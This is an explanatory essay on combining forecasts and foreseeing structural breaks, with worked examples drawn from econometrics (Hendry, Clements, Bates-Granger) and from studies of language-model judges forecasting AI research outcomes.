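Combining forecasts works like insurance. Compared with the uncorrected forecast, the combined forecast adds 0.0225 a month to the laboratory's squared error while nothing changes and reduces it by 0.165 a month after a break. Judged by squared error, combining is worthwhile if more than about one month in eight follows a break that nobody has repaired, while one month in 30 is enough if the measure is payoff.

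For any two forecasts, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. If the errors are 0.6 and −0.2, the average forecast misses by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04, while the two forecasts' squared errors average 0.20. Combining forecasts is therefore never worse, on average, than picking one at random, but it can be worse than picking the best one.

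Averaging the two forecasts isn't the best repair in this example either. It is the same as adding half the latest error. Adding the average of the last four errors increases forecast error by the same amount when there is no break, but removes the whole bias by the fifth month after a break. Its total error is lower if the new regime lasts at least five months.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the modern literature to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who worked out the best weights for two forecasts. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have correlation ρ. With weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, the variance of the combined error is

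w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Take two judges whose errors have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, so that the better judge alone has an error variance of 0.09.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better judge | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
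| 0 | 0.64 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.108 |

The gain shrinks as the errors become more alike. At a correlation of 0.75, the weaker judge adds nothing.

In practice, a laboratory has to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors. For two forecasts, estimating the weight from n outcomes adds roughly 1/n of the combined variance to the squared error. Equal weights are slightly wrong but need no estimation, and in this example they do better than estimated weights until the laboratory has about a dozen outcomes. With ten judges, the laboratory has to estimate nine weights, so the added error is about nine times as large.

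Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat elaborate weighting schemes, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* gives the same explanation as the calculation above, that equal weights remove estimation error but don't use what the training data show about each forecast.

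### A break that pushes models in different directions

Estimation error explains why simple weights work, but not why pooling often beats the best single model. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, point out that pooling shouldn't do this under the older theory, in which the forecaster has a good model and the economy doesn't change. Adding a worse forecast to the best one would then only do harm. Pooling can help when every model is incomplete and the economy shifts, because a shift may push one model's forecasts up and another's down.

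Hendry and Clements work this out for two incomplete models in *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002, journal version 2004). In research terms, suppose a project's payoff rises by 1 for each unit of data and by 1 for each unit of computing power. One model uses only data and the other only computing power. In the past, projects with more data also had more computing power, so the data model estimates a gain of 2.13 per unit of data.

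Now the average amount of data rises by 1, computing power stays the same, and payoffs rise by 1. The data model forecasts a rise of 2.13, which is 1.13 too high, and the computing model forecasts no rise, which is 1 too low. The average of the two forecasts is only 0.06 too high. The table gives mean squared errors from simulations with these numbers, in which the models had 20 past observations.

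| Case | Data model | Computing model | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Shift, inputs used to rise together | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Shift, one input used to fall as the other rose | 2.54 | 1.64 | 1.94 | 1.49 |

In the second row, the shift barely worsens the average forecast. In the last row, the data model gave data almost no weight, because projects with more data used to have less computing power. After the shift, both models forecast about 1 too low, and the average is worse than the better model's forecast.

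Hendry and Clements also reworked an example from the 1969 paper, which forecast the output of British gas, electricity and water from 1950 to 1965. A straight-line trend was 2.1 points too low on average and an exponential trend 1.1 points too high. The exponential trend had a total squared error of 84.4. Giving the straight line a weight of 16% lowered this to 78.8, although nobody could have known that weight in advance. Correcting the exponential forecasts for their past average error lowered the total to 77.0 without any pooling, and after that correction no mixture with positive weights did better than the exponential model alone. A differenced version of the exponential model had a total squared error of 59.0. Much of the benefit of pooling here came from biases that a forecaster could have corrected directly.

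Estimated weights have a further weakness when breaks recur. Hendry and Clements note that a model may have a good record only because no break has yet affected it. It then gets a large weight, and the combined forecast does badly when a break does affect it. The running example is an extreme case. Before the break, the corrected forecast has larger errors than the uncorrected one, and the two sets of errors are correlated just enough that the best weight on the corrected forecast is zero. A laboratory that fitted its weights to the years before the break would therefore have given the corrected forecast no weight, and would have had no protection when the break came.

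### Averaging windows and probabilities

A forecaster with only one model can still combine forecasts by fitting it to several stretches of past data. Suppose the payoffs from a type of research have no persistence, and their mean shifted 12 months ago by d times the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows how much each estimate of the mean adds to the squared forecast error, in units of the noise variance. The last column is for the average of the estimates from the latest 12, 24, 48 and 96 months.

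| d | Latest 96 months | Latest 12 months | Average of four windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The average is never the worst choice, and it is the best one for the smallest shift, which a test would probably miss. After a large shift, it still relies on a lot of outdated data. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Hashem Pesaran and Andreas Pick applied this kind of averaging to weekly returns on futures contracts for 20 share indices and got smaller typical errors than with some competing methods.

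Probability forecasts can also be pooled by averaging them, using the weights that would have given the highest probability to what actually happened. Suppose judge X gave the correct journal tier a probability of 60% in nine cases out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, while judge Y gave it 30% every time. X has the better record by the usual logarithmic score, but the best pool still gives Y a weight of 17%, as protection against cases like the tenth. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, John Geweke and Gianni Amisano combined six models of S&P 500 returns and also found that some models that were clearly inferior on their own had positive weights in the best pool.

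These weights also depend on the record. If the tenth case had not happened yet, the best weight on Y would have been zero.

### When every model is wrong together

If a break comes after the forecasts, Hendry and Clements expect all models to fail, usually in the same direction, so that averaging neither helps nor hurts. Suppose ten judges all learned from the old regime and all forecast 0.5 too high for type A. Payoff noise has its usual standard deviation of 0.3, and each judge also makes an independent mistake of about 0.2. The mean squared error is 0.38 for one judge and 0.344 for the average of all ten. Averaging a thousand judges would still leave an error of about 0.34, because averaging removes only the independent mistakes.

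The economic forecasts described earlier show this on a large scale. Each figure from Consensus Economics was already an average of many forecasters' predictions, yet the averages from April of the year before each recession predicted only 5 of 153 recessions.

Wang and colleagues warn that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, since forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that combinations are more valuable when the methods are diverse enough that their errors are not highly correlated. If a laboratory trained ten judges on the same 2015–2020 papers with different random starting points, combining their forecasts could give a steadier result but almost no protection against a break in 2021.

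### Pools of research judges

Gong and colleagues averaged the tier probabilities of two judges and compared the result with the best single judge in each field. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points in economics, 1.6 in management and 1.5 in communication. It did not change in psychology and fell by between 0.5 and 2 points in the other four fields. In every field, pools of three judges were worse than the best single judge.

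These changes are small, since most fields have 200 test ideas and two percentage points is four of them. Gong and colleagues suggest that pooling helps when the judges are about equally accurate, as in management and economics. In other fields, one judge was usually about five points ahead, and the weaker judge pulled the average down.

Comparing the combined forecast with the best single judge is also a strict test, because nobody can be sure which judge is best until the outcomes arrive. The best judge was built on Qwen3-30B in six fields, on Qwen3-4B in management and on GPT-4.1-nano in business and finance. Combining forecasts insures against picking the wrong judge, and this comparison leaves out that benefit.

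The management experiment on older decisions is closer to a test of pooling after a change. Adding a second judge gave only one more right answer out of 120. The second judge was trained on the same 2015–2020 decisions as the first, so it could add little that the first had missed.

The management judges tend to agree with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of them scored between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 among the human raters. When all four gave an idea the top label, they were right all 14 times. That is useful in a stable field, but if the standard for the top tier had risen since the judges were trained, they could all have kept agreeing while applying the old one.

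Human experts seem to make different mistakes from the judges. On the 89 ideas where the experts had a clear majority, the experts, the two-judge pool or both gave the right tier 77.5% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate one would expect if their mistakes were independent, assuming the pool was as accurate on these ideas as on all 120. A laboratory can't reach 77.5%, since it doesn't know which side to believe when they disagree. But the result suggests that editors, though less accurate than the judges, could add more to a pool than a third judge trained on the same record.

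Trehan and Chopra measured agreement between eight general language models with no special training in predicting payoffs. Like the people in the pilot, each model chose between a paper's own next step and one from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair of steps in both orders, so it could choose the paper's own step twice, choose the other step twice, or change its answer with the order. Depending on the pair of models, the two had the same result in 51% to 80% of cases, with an average of 62%. Two models with typical shares of the three results would match about 41% of the time by chance.

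The models also shared preferences that the authors did not have. On average, two models both consistently chose the other step over the authors' in 15.6% of cases, compared with about 7% if their choices were independent. In 24 of the 80 cases, at least half of the models made that choice, and a vote among all eight would have hidden the disagreement with the authors. Some of these choices may still have been good. All three pairs of models from the same company agreed more than average.

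Some of the shared preferences were for scaling a method up or testing how widely it applies. Trehan and Chopra present these counts only as description, because they did not adjust for how often each kind of step was available. If the preference is real and scaling became less useful, a laboratory that polled eight models could still get the same bad advice from most of them.

### What a useful pool would need

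The members of a pool should differ in whatever a break is likely to change. The most direct way to do this is to train them on different periods. A judge trained only on the latest outcomes will be noisier than one trained on the full record, but less influenced by the old regime. For the management judges, changing the training years helped far more than adding a second judge trained on the same years.

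Combining forecasts of different payoff measures protects against changes in the measures themselves. If researchers start citing papers differently, a judge that predicts citations will go wrong, but one that predicts whether other groups can reproduce a result may not. Because the two forecasts are in different units, the laboratory would have to average the ranks they give to its ideas. It also needs a clear goal for the pool, because an average of citations and reproducibility may not measure what it wants to know.

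The combined forecasts should also come from different methods. Hendry and Clements argue for keeping a simple method even if it adds nothing in calm years, since it may forecast best after a break. Alongside its language-model judges, a laboratory could keep a rule that uses each field's latest average payoff as its forecast.

The share of each kind of judge matters as much as the variety. Some months after A's mean has fallen to 0, the uncorrected forecast for A averages 0.5 and the corrected one averages 0. A pool of nine uncorrected judges and one corrected judge then has an average forecast of 0.45, which is above type B's 0.4, so the laboratory stays with A. The pool switches to B only if the corrected judges have more than a fifth of the weight.

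Hendry and Clements suggest using medians, or averages that leave out extreme forecasts, so that one very poor forecast can't distort the pooled forecast. After a break this can hurt the laboratory, because the extreme forecast may come from the only judge that has adjusted. With a median, the pool in this example would not switch to B until at least half of its judges had been corrected.

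## Can a break be foreseen?

Forecasters can correct a forecast only after its first miss, and pooling forecasts only limits the loss. A laboratory that could foresee a break would move its staff before the payoffs changed.

### What a forecast of a break requires

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, give six conditions that must all hold for a forecaster to predict a break. They illustrate the conditions with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the financial crisis.

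| Condition | Tsunami | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Something before the break makes it predictable | Yes, the undersea earthquake | Partly, such as subprime lending and heavy borrowing |
| Relevant information exists | Yes, sensors of a type used in the Pacific could have tracked the wave | Partly |
| The forecaster has it at the forecast origin | No, the Indian Ocean had no such sensors | Partly, as many hidden loans came to light later |
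| The forecasting model uses it | Yes, in models for the Pacific | No |
| There is a sound way to choose the model | Yes, from physics | Economists disagree |
| The forecast is accurate enough to use, with a correct margin of error | Yes, for the time and place of impact | No, the margins are very wide |

Only one condition for forecasting the tsunami was unmet, and governments have since met it by installing sensors. Several were unmet for the financial crisis. Some of the crisis's causes were also decisions that could have gone the other way, such as letting the bank Lehman Brothers fail after arranging a rescue for Bear Stearns. Castle and her co-authors acknowledge that they have no clear example of a successful forecast of an economic break.

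A forecast can also change the outcome. If a mechanic warns that worn brakes will cause an accident and the driver repairs them, the accident is avoided, but the warning wasn't wrong. In research, a trusted forecast that a line of work is about to succeed may instead make the break happen sooner by attracting people to that work.

The conditions are easier to apply if we separate information about regular forces from information about break drivers. In the British money example, incomes, prices and interest rates are regular forces, which explain how much money people hold from one quarter to the next. The 1984 law is a break driver because it changed how people responded to those forces. A research judge that reads titles and abstracts has information only about regular forces. A new instrument, a public dataset or a fall in the price of computing could be a break driver, but it appears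 in the judge's data only after people have written papers that rely on it.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish intrinsic, instance and extrinsic unpredictability. The Oxford Martin School explains the terms with dice. Intrinsic unpredictability is like rolling three sixes in a row, which should happen once in 216 tries, though nobody knows when. Instance unpredictability is like rolling ten sixes in a row, which should happen once in 60 million tries, so it is a shock even though the odds are known. Extrinsic unpredictability is like a cheat switching on a magnet that favours sixes, which changes the odds without the other players knowing.

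| Kind | Example in type A research | Effect of a longer record |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | An ordinary month pays 0.3 less than the forecast | Measures the noise better but does not reduce it |
| Instance | One paper pays 50 times the average | Improves the estimate of how often this happens, but not when |
| Extrinsic | The mean falls from 1 to 0 | None, if the extra months come from the old regime |

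New variables can improve prediction more than a longer record can. If team size affects payoffs and the judge starts to observe it, some of what looked like noise becomes predictable. Rare events are hard even to count, because a 100-month record has only about a 10% chance of containing an event that happens on average once in 1,000 months. To foresee a shift, the useful data are those on what causes it.

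An extreme draw and a shift can be hard to tell apart at first, but Hendry and Mizon point out that independent extreme draws rarely occur one after another. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance that two independent draws in a row are both at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 10,000. A run of extreme results is therefore much more likely to come from a shift.

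### Two recession indicators

The best-known candidate for an early warning in economics is the yield curve, which compares interest rates on short-term and long-term government bonds. Lenders usually want a higher rate for ten years than for three months. But if they expect a recession, they also expect the central bank to cut rates, and the yield curve can invert, meaning the ten-year rate drops below the three-month rate.

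The yield curve inverted before each of the eight US recessions between 1969 and 2020, on average nearly a year ahead. The one clear false alarm was in 1966. The curve inverted again in autumn 2022 and stayed that way for about two years. In spring 2023, the New York Fed's model, which uses the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, put the chance of a recession a year later at about 70%. No recession began in 2023 or 2024.

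This failure was less surprising than the indicator's reputation suggested. Eight correct warnings out of nine is a short record. A common adjustment for small samples adds one success and one failure, giving the next warning a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of being right. One of the eight was probably lucky, because bond investors in 2019 could not have known about the pandemic that caused the 2020 recession. Counting that warning as a miss lowers the estimate to 73%.

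Economists have suggested that higher rates reached American households slowly because many had fixed-rate mortgages. They have also suggested that lenders expected falling inflation to bring down short-term rates without a recession. If either is right, the link between the indicator and recessions had changed, so the fourth condition failed. Castle and colleagues find the record of leading indicators in general unimpressive. They suspect that bettors in prediction markets, like most economic forecasters, assume no shift is coming.

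The Sahm rule is meant only to signal that a recession has begun. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. The rule is met when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average in the previous year. Unemployment met this condition by the middle of 2008. That December, the committee that dates US recessions announced that one had started a year earlier.

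In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13%, up from a low of 3.6%. This triggered the Sahm rule, but no recession followed that year. Sahm doubted the signal, partly because unemployment had risen as more people looked for work. She had designed the rule around past recessions, so its clean record before 2019 was not an independent test. In its first five years the rule gave one correct signal, in 2020, and one false alarm.

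Unemployment figures arrive within days of the end of each month, so the rule does not need to foresee anything. A similar rule could work for a research laboratory that judges work by benchmark results, but not for a laboratory that waits three years for citations.

### Learning from earlier breaks

Some breaks repeat, and a model can learn from them. A regime-switching model assumes that a series moves between a few states. For type A, it might have a good state with a mean of 1 and a bad state with a mean of 0, and estimate the monthly chance of moving from one to the other. If the series is in the good state and that chance is 1%, the model's forecast of next month's mean is 0.99, which allows for a break without predicting its date.

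Estimating the chance of a break requires data that contain several breaks. With one break in 100 months, the estimate is 1% a month, but the 95% range runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from one break every three centuries to one every 18 months. With five breaks in 500 months, the estimate is still 1%, but the range narrows to 0.3% to 2.3%, or one break every 4 to 26 years.

A threshold model goes further by linking the change of state to a variable. Castle and her co-authors give the example of a bank whose assets are worth only about 5% more than its debts. An ordinary fall of that size in the value of its loans makes it bankrupt, so a small change in an observable variable causes a large break.

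They also tested a smooth version of such a model on artificial data generated by the model itself. When breaks were moderate in size and fairly frequent, it forecast about as well as two simple models without breaks. When breaks were small, or large but rare, the simple models were often better. The threshold model had a clear advantage for some forecasts made just before a break, but even there the simple models were better if breaks were large or very frequent. A model with the right form can therefore forecast worse than one with the wrong form because the data contain too few breaks to estimate its threshold.

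In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann estimate how large past breaks were and how long regimes lasted, then allow for new breaks in the forecast period. They report better forecasts of US Treasury bill rates than several alternatives. Hendry and Mizon doubt that anyone could specify a distribution of breaks that remains valid, because innovation keeps producing new kinds of break. The many similar shifts in interest rates favour the first approach, but the dated breaks in machine learning are few and have different causes, which favours Hendry and Mizon's view.

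Once a change has started, a forecaster can sometimes use evidence from elsewhere to predict its course. After British banks began to pay interest on everyday accounts, Hendry and Ericsson forecast how quickly people would respond. They used a learning curve that Hendry and two other researchers had estimated from American data.

### What was public before September 2024

The first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, relied on reinforcement learning and on more computation for each answer. Researchers outside the company had already published work on both.

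In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, and retrained the model on it. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematical proofs that a computer could check. Together with a second system, it solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

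In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI reported that using a second model to choose the best of many attempts at school mathematics problems helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that, on some problems, giving a model extra computation at answer time could work better than using a model 14 times larger. Longer answers were also becoming affordable, as the price of output from OpenAI's leading model fell from $60 per million tokens (word fragments) in March 2023 to $15 in May 2024.

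A few people put these signs together. Noam Brown, whose poker programs calculated at length before each move, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and said publicly that a general version of the method could bring huge benefits, even if answers cost 1,000 times more. He drew on experience from games, much as Hendry and Ericsson drew on experience from America. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in a widely read essay that models would soon learn to use far more thinking time. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had a secret project on reasoning.

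The first two conditions therefore held, and the third held in part, though the most useful evidence was probably OpenAI's unpublished test results. No public model used these results to predict the date or size of the jump.

A simulation by Castle and her co-authors suggests why a model trained on the record would have struggled. One variable, z, had no effect on another, y, until month 95, when each unit of z began to add one unit to y. The forecaster could see z throughout, but every method tested missed y in the first month of the break by about four standard deviations of the noise, except an infeasible benchmark that was given the new effect in advance. Re-estimating the effect on all the data gave a figure close to zero even five months later, because the old months outweighed the new ones. Estimating it only on months after the break gave roughly the right answer within a few months.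 Thinking time may have been a variable like z. Earlier models could write longer answers, but they gained much less from doing so than models that developers had trained to reason at length.

There were also promising signs for other research directions. Mamba, a new design for language models, appeared in December 2023, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a proposed replacement for a basic part of neural networks, followed in April 2024. Other researchers were merging several trained models into one, or building autonomous agents out of prompts. All of these had striking early results and enthusiastic followers. Agents did become important later, probably in part because reasoning models made them more reliable. A laboratory in mid-2024 would have had good reasons to back any of them.

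### How well forecasters of science do

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 98,000 papers on AI. Models can learn from papers posted from October 2023 to September 2024 and must forecast the following year's research. The training period ends less than three weeks after the first reasoning models appeared, so the experiment tests whether the research that followed could have been forecast, although it was not designed around that break.

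One task is to forecast how much each of 202 topics will gain or lose as a share of all papers, which is close to what a laboratory wants to know when it chooses between types of work. The best simple method explained 17% of the variation in these changes, and the best for pairs of topics that appear together explained 19%. Forecasts based on a topic's recent citations had the highest correlation with the actual changes (0.61), but they got the sizes so wrong that predicting the average change for every topic would have been more accurate. Ajith and his co-authors tried only simple methods on this task, so better ones may exist.

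They also simulated a whole year of research. Starting from the literature as it stood on 1 October 2024, the simulation went through the following steps for each day:

1. Draw the number of new papers and the size of each team from past patterns.
2. Predict who works with whom and which earlier papers each team builds on.
3. Have GPT-5 write a title and abstract for each paper.
4. Add the new papers to the literature, so that later papers can build on them.

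To measure diversity, they compared samples of papers with their ten closest neighbours from the same month. The synthetic papers were consistently more alike than the real ones. Their novelty also declined when measured against everything written up to that point, including earlier synthetic papers, but barely declined when measured only against the real papers from before the simulation. The synthetic papers moved away from the old literature but kept repeating ideas from earlier synthetic papers.

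The predicted teams and references were more varied than the real ones, so the narrowing seems to come from the writing step. A new regime may start with a few unusual papers, which a simulation that converges is unlikely to produce. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), a summary by the institute that led the project, reports that highly cited papers were systematically the hardest to predict.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4, the best model, was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four approaches to a problem had worked. When asked whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, all six models were right about half the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.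 Their predicted dates were also too late, by a median of 4 to 26 months.

The result on whether advances happen is weaker evidence about foresight than it looks, because GPT-5.4 was only about one point more accurate on advances it could have read about in its training data than on later ones. The questions may therefore be hard for some other reason, such as small differences in wording between true and false versions.

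The predicted dates could also be late even if the forecasts were good, because the test included only advances that had already happened. Suppose that 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a test includes only those that arrive in the first two. The best forecast for each is five years, but those in the test arrive after one year on average, so even the best forecasts would be four years late.

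Wu and colleagues have begun to collect questions about the future, which avoid this problem. For one question, the models were given the best score on a test of computer use in April 2026, 79.6%, and had to predict when it would reach 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any model predicted.

In a separate comparison on 100 AI advances, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o correctly judged whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The people answered after the events, and although they had to skip any they recognised, some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the main test.

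Panels of forecasters have made similar errors on questions whose answers nobody knew yet. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underpredicted progress on several AI benchmarks. These misses are not independent, since a general underestimate of AI progress would cause all of them, but they can't be a result of choosing questions in hindsight, because the questions were set in advance.

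### Visible causes and hindsight

Some breaks have causes that people can see years ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope launched in December 2021 after decades of planning. Astronomers could expect research on the earliest galaxies to become more productive once it was working, though they could not know what it would find.

Falling computing prices can give a rough date for a break. Suppose a method needs computing that costs £64 million today, a laboratory can spend £1 million, and the price halves every 18 months. The method becomes affordable after six halvings, or nine years. If the estimate of the computing it needs is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by about five years. The forecast also depends on the method working once somebody can afford it.

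The opposing argument is that breaks are generally easier to understand in retrospect than when they occur, as Clements and Hendry write. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends stories and simulations for thinking about breaks from trend, and notes that science fiction explored cyberspace and the attention economy before they existed. A fair test of science fiction's foresight would also count the inventions it imagined that never arrived.

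The same problem affects the list of signs from before September 2024. Suppose that 2 of every 100 lines of research are about to produce a jump, and that promising signs appear in 80% of those lines and 20% of the others. A historian who starts from the jumps finds signs before 80% of them and concludes that they were foreseeable. A laboratory looking forward sees signs in about 21 of the 100 lines, and each of those has a 7.5% chance of producing a jump.

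A line of research that shows signs of a coming jump has about a 1 in 13 chance of making one. That is too low to justify moving all the staff, but it is almost four times the 1 in 50 chance for a line picked at random. If a small trial of one line costs 1 unit, trying every line that shows signs is worthwhile when a jump is worth more than about 13 units to the laboratory. For lines picked at random, a jump would have to be worth more than about 50 units. The laboratory should not leave the choice of trials to a judge trained on past payoffs, because a line that is about to improve may still have a poor record.
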